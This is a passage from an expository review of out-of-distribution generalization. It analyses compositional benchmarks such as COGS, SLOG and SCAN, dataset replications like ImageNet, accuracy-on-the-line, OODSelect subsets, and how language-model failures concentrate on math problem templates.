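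The errors on word classes are strange, because the task needs almost no knowledge of grammar. A program that gives each word its most frequent class in the training set gets 92% of the sentences with a modified subject right, while T5 gets none. For the nine-word sentence "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 produced eleven classes with a verb in third place, which is the usual order for a training sentence with a modified object. T5 had evidently learned which sequences of classes to write, and it still followed them when given an unfamiliar sentence.

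BART has an encoder that turns the input into lists of numbers and a decoder that writes the output from them. Yao and Koller also froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its numbers to predict whether one word has a role in the event named by another, and which role. With 60% of the OOD test sentences added to its training set, the classifier got every role right in 82% of the remaining sentences with a modified subject, compared with 25% for a classifier trained on random numbers. The encoder therefore represents much of the structure that the decoder fails to use.

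However, the classifier scored 0% on modified subjects when trained on the original training set. Since it doesn't have to write formulas, number variables or produce long outputs, its failure points to the lack of evidence in the training data as a cause, alongside any weakness of the decoder. Giving BART the correct syntax tree as input also left its score on modified subjects at 0%. The system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, which only labels words, fails on the same COGS sentences.

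The question-answering version reverses the result, but Yao and Koller warn that it may be too easy. A model can answer many questions about the subject by copying everything to the left of the verb. T5 was also trained to answer questions during pretraining, which may be why it did better than BART.

They therefore wrote a harder set of questions. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", the singular *was* shows that the plate was cooked, while *were* would mean that the cakes were. With one cake and several plates, *was* refers to the cake and *were* to the plates. The training set has three of these four combinations, and the test has the fourth. T5 scored 22% and BART 14%. On similar questions in which the tense of a verb shows which clause it belongs to, T5 scored 16% and BART 37%. Training and test sentences are about the same length.

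Structure may explain less of these low scores than it appears to. Suppose the test combination is the one in "the cake beside plates that were cooked". Then the plate is the answer in the training set only when *plate* and the verb are both singular. A model could learn that narrow rule, make no errors in training, and choose the cake for every test sentence. The harder questions thus have the same weakness as the original test, because the training examples fit both a general rule and a narrow one.

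### Translation into Japanese

Translation keeps the output in ordinary language but requires more than copying. On SLOG's relative clauses with an extracted indirect object, such as "Sam helped the guy that Ben gave a book to", a Transformer trained from scratch scored 4.7% when producing logical forms. Kumon and colleagues reported 43.2% for translating the same type of sentence into Japanese. They suggest translation is easier here because the correct Japanese sentence consists of shorter sequences that all occur in the training outputs, while the logical form needs a new combination of symbols.

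The two experiments differ in more than their output format. Kumon and colleagues also used joined sentences, moved some modified phrases to the front, and gave 100 examples instead of one for words or structures that the test relies on. Any of these changes could account for some of the 38.5-point difference.

Their results for modifiers provide a better comparison because the training conditions are the same. The Transformer correctly translated 68.4% of the sentences with an adjective in the subject, 11.9% of those with a prepositional phrase, and 1.2% of those with a relative clause. Adjectives come before the noun in both English and Japanese. Prepositional phrases follow the noun in English, but their Japanese equivalents precede it, so the model has to reorder the words. The model also correctly translated 99.5% of the sentences with five or six adjectives in a row. A new position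 or greater depth evidently reduces accuracy much less when the output keeps the order of the input.

Llama 2 scored 93.6% on prepositional phrases in the subject, compared with 28.9% for the first LLaMA when generating SLOG's logical forms. Kumon and colleagues caution that Llama 2's pretraining text may have contained these structures.

The drop is also less concentrated in a few structures when the task is translation. The Transformer scored 99.3% on the in-distribution test, but averaged 58.2% on the lexical types that don't require a new verb form and 45.2% on the structural types. Most of the drop would remain even without the structural types.

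### More kinds of noun phrase in training

Moisio and colleagues think the important difference between lexical and structural types is the variety of the training examples. They define the type diversity of a category as the number of grammar rules that build phrases of that category. "A cat" and "the mouse" come from the same rule, which combines an article with a noun, so they add only one to the diversity of noun phrases. "A cat on a mat" comes from another rule. A new word also counts as a rule, so the same definition applies to words and structures.

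By this measure, COGS is very uneven. It has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple nouns, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. A model can learn from hundreds of examples that nouns are interchangeable, but it has much less evidence that different kinds of noun phrase are interchangeable too.

To test this, Moisio and colleagues added new kinds of noun phrase to the COGS training set while keeping prepositional phrases out of subjects. They also separated events from roles in the logical forms and ignored the order of the parts when scoring. Each row of the table adds to the training set in the row above, and the scores are averages over 12 runs of a Transformer trained from scratch.

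| Training set | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in the subject (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| + participles in subjects | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| + participles in objects | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | 26.0 | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | 55.4 | 18.2 |
| + plurals | 69.3 | 12.7 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 | 1.9 |

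The first row already includes 60% more examples than COGS, made by swapping words in existing sentences, so the later gains don't simply come from having more data. Adding seven verb tenses served as another control, because it makes the sentences more varied without adding a new kind of noun phrase. It raised the score by 4 points, well within the variation between runs.

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. The artificial phrases have the form "the dog a2 a deck", where *a2* is an invented word, and their logical form is

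`PrepArtif2.a2(v1, v2)`

A prepositional phrase in the same notation would have the logical form `Nmod.on(v1, v2)`. The two are identical apart from the label and the invented word. The artificial phrases therefore nearly supply the structure being tested, much like the easy version of the participles. The rise from 1.7% to 73.3% with ordinary English phrases is more convincing, and is large enough to show that the original score of zero depended heavily on the training set.

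The size of each gain depends on the order of the additions. Relative clauses added 29.4 points as the fourth addition, but the experiment doesn't show what they would have added alone.

### The same test on SCAN and SLOG

SCAN is an older benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look left twice" into a sequence of actions. Its commands are simple enough that Moisio and colleagues could vary the diversity of three categories independently: verbs, verb phrases, and larger commands that repeat or reorder three verb phrases. They withheld one member of each category from all but the simplest training examples. Then they added different numbers of invented members, up to 90 verbs, 90 kinds of verb phrase and 16 kinds of larger command. This gave 120 training sets of nearly equal size, each used for 14 runs.

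Accuracy on the withheld member was about 0–3% with little diversity and rose to 60–90% with more, both for verbs, which test lexical generalization, and for the two kinds of structure. The new phrases made the training set less like the unchanged test set, so compound divergence rose along with accuracy, although higher divergence normally predicts lower accuracy.

Adding the wrong kind of diversity to the training data can lower accuracy. With 90 added verbs, accuracy on the withheld verb fell from 93% to 76% when the number of added verb phrases rose from 0 to 90. The training sets were about the same size, so each verb probably had fewer examples when the phrases were added.

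The SCAN result may exaggerate the similarity between words and structures. Each structure in SCAN has its own marker word, such as *opposite*, and the output depends on that word in a fixed way, so the structure may be nearly as easy to learn as a verb. In COGS, several prepositions can introduce the same structure, and no single word identifies a modified subject. Moisio and colleagues mention this difference.

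SLOG is a harder test. Moisio and colleagues left out three types of deep nesting, which require variable names missing from training, and one type that is already easy. On the other 13 types, changing the logical forms and adding adjectives, participles, plurals and tenses raised the Transformer's average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. The gains varied widely by type. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% on center embedding at depth 3, and from near zero to about 35% on prepositional phrases in the subject. On relative clauses in the subject, it rose only from 0.0% to 1.8% with the additional noun phrases.

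The order of the formula's parts was the main factor for some types. The logical form of "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" has a question mark in place of the recipient. With the parts in the original order, the models wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of the outputs for this type, usually by marking the thing returned as unknown too. With the same input sentences, the figure fell to 18.1% in the new order, which introduces the jacket before assigning the roles.

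These experiments therefore support two causes, whose relative importance differs by type. A model that still gets more than half of the SLOG items wrong may need further kinds of variety, or it may have limitations that neither change addresses. All of these Transformers were small and had no pretraining, and Moisio and colleagues used only one configuration for each experiment. They don't claim that enough diversity would lead to perfect generalization.

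### Is it fair to expect the right answer?

The importance of the training data raises the question of whether COGS gave its models enough information. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) had proposed a standard for this before COGS existed, in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. Their standard uses a simple hypothetical learner that memorizes how each operation in a task applies to each kind of input. A training set is fair if it shows this learner every combination that the test will need.

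Moisio and colleagues apply the standard to COGS. In the training set, the operation that combines a subject with the rest of the sentence appears with simple noun phrases, which all have the same kind of logical form, so testing a new noun as the subject is fair. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a different kind of logical form and never occurs as a subject in training, so the test on modified subjects is unfair by this standard. The two tests of nesting are also unfair by this standard.

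Wu and colleagues cautiously agree that a learner could reasonably settle on the narrow rule that only objects take modifiers. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, for example in case endings or in the use of definite nouns, and children presumably learn some of these differences by noticing what they never hear. Wu and colleagues still think it is worth finding out which models learn the general rule.

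Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the test on modified subjects ill-posed. As Moisio and colleagues report it, the argument has three parts:

- A lexical test becomes harder when the tested word no longer resembles other words of its class in the training data.
- The structural test becomes easier when the training set includes some of the test sentences.
- Pretrained models, which have met the structure elsewhere, have no trouble with it.

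Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural tests in COGS are harder than the lexical ones. A hard question can still have a right answer that a good learner should find. They also object that Geiger and colleagues describe their standard both as sufficient for fairness and as a minimal requirement. If the standard were a requirement, no test of structural generalization could be fair.

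The third part of the argument also can't hold for every output format. The pretraining data for T5 and BART must have included many subjects with prepositional phrases, but both models scored 0% when they had to produce COGS logical forms. Pretraining on the English structure evidently isn't enough if the matching output is new.

Moisio and colleagues also appeal to human readers, who can understand a sentence with a very long and unusual subject on first reading. This shows that structural generalization is possible, but such readers have met many other kinds of complex subject, so their experience is closer to the enriched training set than to the original one. Kim and Linzen argue that even children who hear some modified subjects have probably not heard them in every position, such as the subject of a clause two levels deep, and still have to generalize to the positions they haven't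 heard.

The original COGS training set is enough for the AM-Parser to get most modified subjects right, but that parser's hand-written rules already treat noun phrases alike wherever they occur. The small Transformers had no such rules and needed more kinds of noun phrase in their training data to generalize in the same way. Their scores of zero on the original test are good evidence that they lack a built-in preference for the general rule, but much weaker evidence that they can't learn it.

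## Natural shifts in images, questions and materials

When nobody designed the shift, as with a new batch of photographs or a move from Wikipedia to Reddit posts, an analyst has to choose the categories afterwards. In several studies from 2019 and 2020, the obvious categories explained little of the accuracy drop. More recent work suggests that such drops can still be concentrated in a few groups, but ones that are harder to name.

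### Video frames that look the same

Neighboring frames of a video usually look identical to a person. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers treat them alike. They assembled 3,139 anchor frames, each from a different video, and about 20 neighboring frames within a third of a second of each anchor. Four people reviewed the anchor-neighbor pairs and discarded any whose frames looked different or that had a wrong label.

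The original score is accuracy on the anchor frames. For the perturbed score, an anchor counts as correct only if the model classifies all its neighbors correctly. The drop therefore compares an ordinary frame with the worst of about 20, which is a harsher test than comparing two averages.

The best classifier in the study, a network called ResNet-152 with extra training on video frames, lost 14.4 points on the first of two datasets, which has 30 classes of object. The median drop across the classes was 14.0 points. On the second dataset the total drop was 8.9 points and the median 6.7. (Other tables in the paper imply total drops of 14.6 and 8.2 for the same model.)

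If a handful of classes had caused the whole drop, most classes would have lost nothing and the median drop would be zero. The median is only a loose check, however, because with 30 equally common classes, none of which improved, a mean drop of 14.4 and a median of 14.0 would still allow three classes to account for up to 58% of the loss. The scores for individual classes are better evidence. Shankar and colleagues found a few especially hard classes, such as lions and monkeys, but also losses in most of the others. The second dataset is somewhat more uneven, since its total drop is a third larger than its median. Some of its classes are also tiny. It has only four anchor frames of zebras, so a single failure lowers their score by 25 points.

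Other groupings gave similar results. The drop was between 12.8 and 16.6 points at each of the three most common frame rates. Video files store some frames in full and others as differences from their neighbors. Removing one of the compressed kinds made the largest change, reducing the drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but it left only 415 of the 1,109 anchor frames. Deleting frames can also leave fewer neighbors per anchor, which gives the model fewer chances to fail, so deleting frames at random might produce part of the same improvement.

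An accuracy drop that is spread over classes may still be concentrated in another way. The score for lions is an average over many videos, and most of the failures could come from videos where the lion turns its head or passes behind grass. Class labels identify the object but don't record the small changes in its appearance that make up the shift in this experiment.

### Reweighting scores on questions

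Miller and colleagues used a different test for their question-answering data, comparing models with people. On their new test sets, the average F1 score of more than 100 models fell by 3.8 points for New York Times articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. People who answered about 1,000 questions from each set lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so at most a small part of the models' drop can be explained by the new sets being harder for any reader.

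Perhaps the Reddit questions simply include more of the kinds that models already found hard on Wikipedia. Reweighting tests this by averaging a model's Wikipedia scores on each kind of question, weighted by how common that kind is among the Reddit questions, to predict its Reddit score.

In an example from the paper, half of the old test's questions have a noun phrase as the answer and half have a place. A model scores 100 on the first kind and 75 on the second, averaging 87.5. If the new test has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the predicted score is 82.5. If the actual score is close to that, the change in mix explains the drop.

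Miller and colleagues divided the questions in three ways. The first was by type of answer, such as a person, a number or an adjective phrase. The second was by syntactic divergence, which measures how much the question's grammar differs from that of the sentence containing the answer. The third was by the type of reasoning required, which they labeled by hand for 192 questions from each test set.

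| Kinds of question | Predicted loss on Reddit (F1 points) |
|---|---|
| Type of answer | 2–3 |
| Syntactic divergence | 1.9 |
| Type of reasoning | almost 0 |
| Observed loss | 14.0 |

The mix of questions had changed. The share that require world knowledge to match their wording to the text was 8.3% on Wikipedia and 20.3% on Reddit. But the change in mix had almost no effect on the predicted scores. Small differences in passage length didn't explain the loss either.

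The predicted loss is the mix term from the formula for tests with different proportions. Since the prediction failed, most of the loss lies within the categories. Models did worse on Reddit questions than on Wikipedia questions of the same kind, though not necessarily by the same amount for every kind. In the earlier invented example, reweighting would predict no loss, even though structures A and B cause 87% of the drop. Detecting a similar concentration on Reddit would require the score on each kind of question in the Reddit test, which reweighting doesn't use.

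At least three crowdworkers had answered each question, and Miller and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many workers gave the same answer. Models' scores dropped less on questions with more agreement. Agreement doesn't depend on any model's answer, so it could be used to group questions when calculating each group's share of the drop. But it doesn't explain the drop well, because people may disagree about a question for many reasons, including vague wording and several acceptable answers.

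### The ImageNet replication and its dispute

When Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on their new ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. They considered whether the new test set might contain more pictures from what they call harder modes, regions of the data that are difficult to classify. With 10,000 pictures, chance alone could move the score by only about one point, but they did not rule out that a systematic difference in how they chose the pictures had favored harder modes.

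Their own experiments show that the choice of pictures matters a lot. They recorded each candidate picture's selection frequency, the fraction of crowdworkers who selected it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
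| Pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labeled pictures from Flickr, yet accuracy varies by almost 14 points between them. The first set is the main replication, because its selection frequencies are closest to those of the original pictures, which averaged 0.71. The large drop in accuracy on this set was surprising, because the set seemed to match the original on the property that mattered most.

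In 2020, Logan Engstrom and others disputed the quality of that match. They argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in the selection frequencies had made the new pictures harder. Suppose seven of ten workers select a picture. If it comes from a pool of raw search results, many of which fit their label poorly, its true frequency is probably below 70% and the seven votes were partly luck. Pictures in the original test set had already passed checks, so the same result for them is less likely to be luck. Matching the measured frequencies therefore fills the new test set with pictures whose true frequencies are lower. After collecting more ratings and correcting for this bias, Engstrom's group estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

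If that estimate is right, most of the drop comes from a change in the mix of pictures, from clear examples of a class toward less clear ones. The change is gradual, and it doesn't identify a few kinds of picture to delete. Recht and colleagues suggested that object size, photographic filters and unusual poses might make a picture hard, but left open whether any short description would cover the difference.

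They could test more explanations on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. They had kept the proportion of pictures for each search keyword the same in the new set, such as the share of airplanes that were stealth bombers, so a change in the mix of these subclasses is unlikely to have caused the drop. A network they trained to tell new pictures from old ones was right at most 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Nine students who labeled the hardest pictures from both sets did no worse on the new ones.

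An unusually easy group in the original test can also cause a drop. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures are near-copies of training pictures, and most models get almost all of these right. A model that scores 93% overall and 100% on the near-copies must score about 92.4% on the rest:

`0.93 = 0.08 × 1.00 + 0.92 × 0.924`

Deleting the near-copies from the original test would therefore reduce the drop by only about 0.6 of the 8 to 9 points that such a model loses.

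### Accuracy on the line

In all these studies, a model's score on the original test predicts its score on the new one well. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

`new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2`

so a model with 80% on the original test should get about 68.6% on the new one. Models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. The name comes from a 2021 paper led by John Miller, who also led the question-answering study. Many researchers have taken the pattern as good news because it suggests that ordinary progress on the original test also improves performance elsewhere.

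Recht and colleagues describe one way in which such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, then

`accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))`

With v = 1, a model of skill 1.5 scores 85.6% when the mean difficulty is 0 and 76.0% when it is 0.5. Applying the inverse of Φ to the old and new scores, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, makes their relationship exactly linear. In this theoretical model, the loss is spread over the whole range of difficulty. Recht and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

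A drop concentrated entirely in one subset of items can also produce a line. Suppose every model fails on the same 15% of OOD items and keeps its ID accuracy on the rest. OOD accuracy is then exactly 0.85 times ID accuracy, so the models fall on a straight line. This example doesn't fit ImageNet or CIFAR-10, where the slopes are greater than 1, but it shows that we can't tell from a line in a plot of averages whether the loss is spread out.

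### Materials with an unfamiliar element

In one case from materials science, a few named categories cause much of the drop in performance. Researchers train models to predict properties of a compound, such as its energy, from its composition and crystal structure. A common OOD test is to train on compounds that lack a certain element and test on compounds that contain it. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports results for more than 700 tasks of this sort, each defined by a missing element or type of crystal structure.

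The models, including fairly simple ones built from decision trees, did well on most of the tasks. The hard tasks included those on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The researchers compared the models' representations of the compounds and found that most of the supposedly new ones lay in regions that the training data covered well, while the compounds in the hard tasks lay mostly outside those regions. More training data or longer training helped little on the hard tasks and sometimes made the results worse.

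Averaging over all the tasks would therefore hide a few serious failures among many tests that were not very difficult. But the comparison between elements isn't entirely even, because oxygen occurs in so many known compounds that leaving it out removes much of the training data as well as one element.

### Searching for items on which better models do worse

No comparable list of categories exists for most photographs or medical images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore search for groups of items directly. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model on ID data but misleads it on OOD data. For example, a model may learn to recognize bobcats partly by the daylight in the training photographs, and then do badly on infrared pictures taken at night. If many models relied on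 such patterns, those with the highest ID accuracy might do worst on OOD data. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this happens more often than accuracy on the line suggests, because averaging hides it.

OODSelect starts with 710 to 4,200 models, depending on the dataset, all trained on the same ID data. They vary in architecture, pretraining and training settings. The method records whether each model gets each OOD item right. It then searches for a subset of these items, of a chosen size S, on which the models with higher ID accuracy have lower accuracy.

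Trying every subset would take far too long, so each item gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the weights step by step to reduce

`correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted items) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²`

Salaudeen and colleagues compute the correlation across models, after the same rescaling by the inverse of Φ. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. To avoid finding a pattern that holds only for the models used in the search, they search with 60% of the models, choose the settings with another 20%, and report correlations for the remaining 20%.

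They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as inverse. The table gives the largest inverse subset they found for each test set, with percentages calculated from the numbers of items. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column is for a set of the same size, made up of the items that the most models got wrong.

| OOD test set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest items |
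|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Objects in photographs (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
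| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The effect is strongest for the chest X-rays, where correlations reach −0.99 on subsets of up to 30,000 images, and weakest for the sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations lead to the same conclusions, but on two of the seven test sets the rank correlation for the largest subset is positive. A few models may be responsible for the negative values on those two sets.

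The sizes are approximate. For the comments, the next size tested after 25,000 was 50,000, where the correlation was 0.98, so the true limit could be anywhere between the two. The search can also miss good subsets. On the slides from hospital 5, it reached −0.62 with 60,000 items but only −0.20 with 45,000.

### How large are the harmful groups?

The first row doesn't imply that better models do worse on 77% of the chest X-rays, and an invented example shows why. In the example, three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and the OOD test contains three kinds of item.

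| Kind of item | Items | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better models do worse | 200 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All models do equally well | 500 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Better models do better | 300 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 64% | 68% | 72% |

Accuracy rises from Model 1 to Model 3 over the whole test, but falls from 74.3% to 68.6% on the 700 items of the first two kinds. This inverse subset contains 70% of the test, but the items that cause the fall make up only 20% of the test. The other 500 items in the subset favor neither the better nor the worse models. The largest inverse subset therefore gives an upper estimate of the size of the harmful group, and is sometimes much larger than that group.

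Items that show an inverse correlation also don't necessarily cause a large share of the drop. Model 3 loses 18 points on this test, and the 200 harmful items contribute 10 of them, or 56%. Model 1 loses 6 points, and the same items contribute 2. On real data, the selected items may even be fairly easy. All the models did better than chance on the selected tumor slides, though some were near or below chance on the selected camera-trap pictures. OODSelect finds items on which higher ID accuracy doesn't help, but calculating how much of the drop they cause still requires the models' accuracies on those items.

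### Checks against chance and difficulty

A search over thousands of items might find an inverse subset in almost any data. Salaudeen and colleagues compare their subsets with random ones of the same sizes, which keep a strongly positive correlation, from 0.79 to 0.99 for the sizes in the table. This shows that a smaller test set alone doesn't cause the reversal, but a random subset is not a fair comparison for one that a search has optimized. The held-out models are a better check, since the search didn't use their answers. In another test, where the held-out models came from entirely different architecture families, the inverse correlations weakened but did not disappear.

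Choosing the OOD pictures that look least like the training data didn't work nearly as well. The ten sketches farthest from the training pictures, as measured by CLIP, still gave a correlation of 0.52. The method searches for subsets of each size separately, yet subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would predict.

These checks vary the models or the selection method, but all use the same items. Because the method selects items using the models' answers, its subsets are not structures in the sense used here, and deleting one would repeat the mistake of selecting on the outcome. A stronger test would be to describe the chosen X-rays, use that description to select new X-rays from the same hospital, and check whether the correlation is negative there too.

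Wrong labels are another possible cause. If a task has two possible answers and the labels of some test items are swapped, a model that is right 80% of the time will score 20% on those items, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 5%. The better model scores lower because it gives the right answer more often. The chest X-ray, tumor and comment tests all have two possible answers.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their comparison with the hardest items guards against this, because the correlation on those items is usually near zero. For the smallest sets it is exactly zero, probably because every model scores zero on them. But it is −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5, roughly as expected if some of those labels were wrong. Mislabeled items could hardly make up 77% of a test set, but as the invented example shows, a much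 smaller number could be enough to give a large subset a negative correlation. The comparison with hard items can't separate the two explanations, and having experts relabel a sample of the selected items would be more informative.

Results for vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, suggest that the particular training data is part of the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without training them on any of these datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected items rose with their accuracy on the ID test, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. If swapped labels dominated the subsets, better vision-language models should do worse on them too. However, these models may have seen the public datasets, including the labels, during pretraining. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against taking the result as evidence of robustness, because both sets are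 equally new to a model trained on neither.

### Can people name what the items share?

In the camera-trap examples, the selected bobcats are often half hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tend to be centered and in daylight, like the training pictures. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from looking at examples, and Salaudeen and colleagues don't report how many selected pictures fit it.

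The chest X-rays come with patient records, which allow a more careful comparison. The selected images differ significantly from the full test set in the patients' sex and race, in the presence of medical devices, and in a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. According to the paper, that category covers 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. With tens of thousands of images, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is much too small to define the group, since almost a third of the selected images fall outside the category and most of the full test set falls within it.

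Salaudeen and colleagues also tried to generate descriptions automatically. One model wrote captions for the pictures, another proposed phrases that might apply more often to the selected pictures than to the others, and CLIP ranked the phrases. For the camera traps, this produced "frost", "motion blur" and "reflections or glare", which are possible. For the sketches, it produced "extreme weather conditions", although the pictures are line drawings of subjects such as dogs and guitars. One of the phrases for a collection of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues concede that the method doesn't give consistent results.

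They suspect that some of the groups have no description in ordinary language, because networks can use features that people don't notice. For example, earlier research found that a model can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and nobody has identified the features it uses. A subset is less useful without a description. A developer who knows that infrared pictures cause failures can collect more of them and warn users about night-time use. With only a list of 1,500 file names, the developer can track progress on those files but can't predict which future pictures will cause failures.

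### Are the benchmarks testing the wrong thing?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2025 paper that Salaudeen wrote with other co-authors, applies the same concern to whole benchmarks. Developers use many of these benchmarks to test whether a training method stops models from relying on spurious correlations. The paper argues that a benchmark can test this only if its shift makes that reliance harmful.

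Suppose, for example, that a classifier has to tell two animals apart, and the background matches the right answer in 90% of the training pictures. If the background still matches in 70% of the OOD pictures, a model that relies on it whenever the animal is hard to see will usually gain from doing so. Its accuracy drops, but stays above that of a model that ignores the background and guesses. The background points to the wrong animal more often than the right one only when it matches in fewer than 50% of the pictures. At 70%, the shortcut improves both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, so the models form a rising line when one is plotted against the other.

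The paper finds accuracy on the line in most of the popular benchmarks it examines and concludes that they are probably misspecified for this purpose. This would help explain why none of the many training methods proposed for OOD data consistently beats ordinary training on the standard benchmarks. If relying on shortcuts never hurts accuracy under a benchmark's shifts, removing them will do little to improve it.

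Others draw a different conclusion from the same lines. If a correlation still helps on the OOD data as a whole, one could argue that it isn't spurious and that a model should use it. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation may help on average because both datasets share a social or historical bias, such as a link between occupation and gender, and may still harm the people it doesn't fit. Both positions seem reasonable for different uses. Average accuracy is enough to estimate how many errors a model will make in a new hospital, provided that the test has the right mix of patients. To find out whether the model has learned to recognize disease, or only something that usually accompanies it, one needs cases where only one of the two is present.

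Salaudeen and colleagues recommend giving priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and offer their selected subsets as a way to obtain them. Because the search selected these subsets to make the correlation negative, finding that another group of similar models does worse on them as ID accuracy rises would add little. A training method that raised accuracy on the selected items without lowering it on the rest would be more interesting, especially if it also worked on new items outside the search.

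## Error breakdowns for large language models

Salaudeen and colleagues could train thousands of models on the same known data, but the training data of large language models is usually private. Outsiders can therefore only conjecture that a structure is new to such a model, and they can't build a true in-distribution test for it. Instead, researchers compare scores on an existing test and an altered version of it, or examine how a model's failures are distributed within a single test. Most results so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them small.

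### Rare failures on template problems

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied failures on problems that models nearly always solve. It used templates based on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), which used an earlier set of such templates, had found that strong models lose accuracy when the details of a familiar problem change. Kim and colleagues tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took a majority vote over 16 or 24 answers to each version and counted ties as failures.

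In several cases, most of a model's failures on a template occurred when one parameter had a particular value. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss's failures on it occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. With 84 golf balls, for example, it answered 12 instead of 24. On a problem about the ratio of sugar to water in coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the number of cups of water in the ratio was 1. In those cases, the model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. On another template, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when an area was 35, and the model multiplied 35 by 43 incorrectly.

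To measure this concentration, Kim and colleagues compared the failures with an even spread over each parameter's values, using the total variation distance. For a parameter with m values, this is

`distance = 1/2 × sum over values of |share of failures − 1/m|`

Suppose a parameter has four values, which account for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the failures. An even spread would be 25% each, so the distance is (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.45. This means 45% of the failures would have to move to other values to make the spread even. The largest possible distance for a parameter with m values is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.75 for four values and 0.95 for twenty, so distances for parameters with different numbers of values aren't directly comparable.

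Kim and colleagues report distances for 17 combinations of model and template. For the most uneven parameter in each combination, the distance ranges from 0.208 to 0.983, with a median of 0.867. They say most of these distances reach 0.9, which is true only after rounding. Before rounding, six of the 17 do.

Some unevenness would arise by chance. On one template, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of the versions, or about 25 in 100,000. If 25 failures fell at random on a parameter with 20 values, the distance would average about 0.35. With 100 values, it would be at least 0.75, because at least 75 values would have no failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations with too few failures, which reduces this problem. It is also implausible that more than 80% of the failures would fall on one value out of many by chance.

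The sampling method that they built on this pattern provides further evidence. It first samples evenly from all versions of a problem, notes which parameter values occur among the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. To keep the estimated failure rate unbiased, a failure on a version that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under even sampling counts a tenth as much. This method reduces the number of tests needed only if failures follow a pattern. On the template with the area of 35, even sampling would need 156 times as many tests to estimate Gemini's failure rate with the same precision. On another template, where Gemini failed 2.59% of the time and the distance was only 0.208, the method saved almost no tests.

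The large reduction in tests appeared only with a vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers on the same template, an even draw needed only 1.06 times as many tests. Voting removes occasional errors, which can occur on any version, and leaves the ones the model makes consistently. The same model's failures can therefore look spread out or concentrated depending on how many answers one samples. T5's errors on COGS similarly became concentrated as its other errors disappeared.

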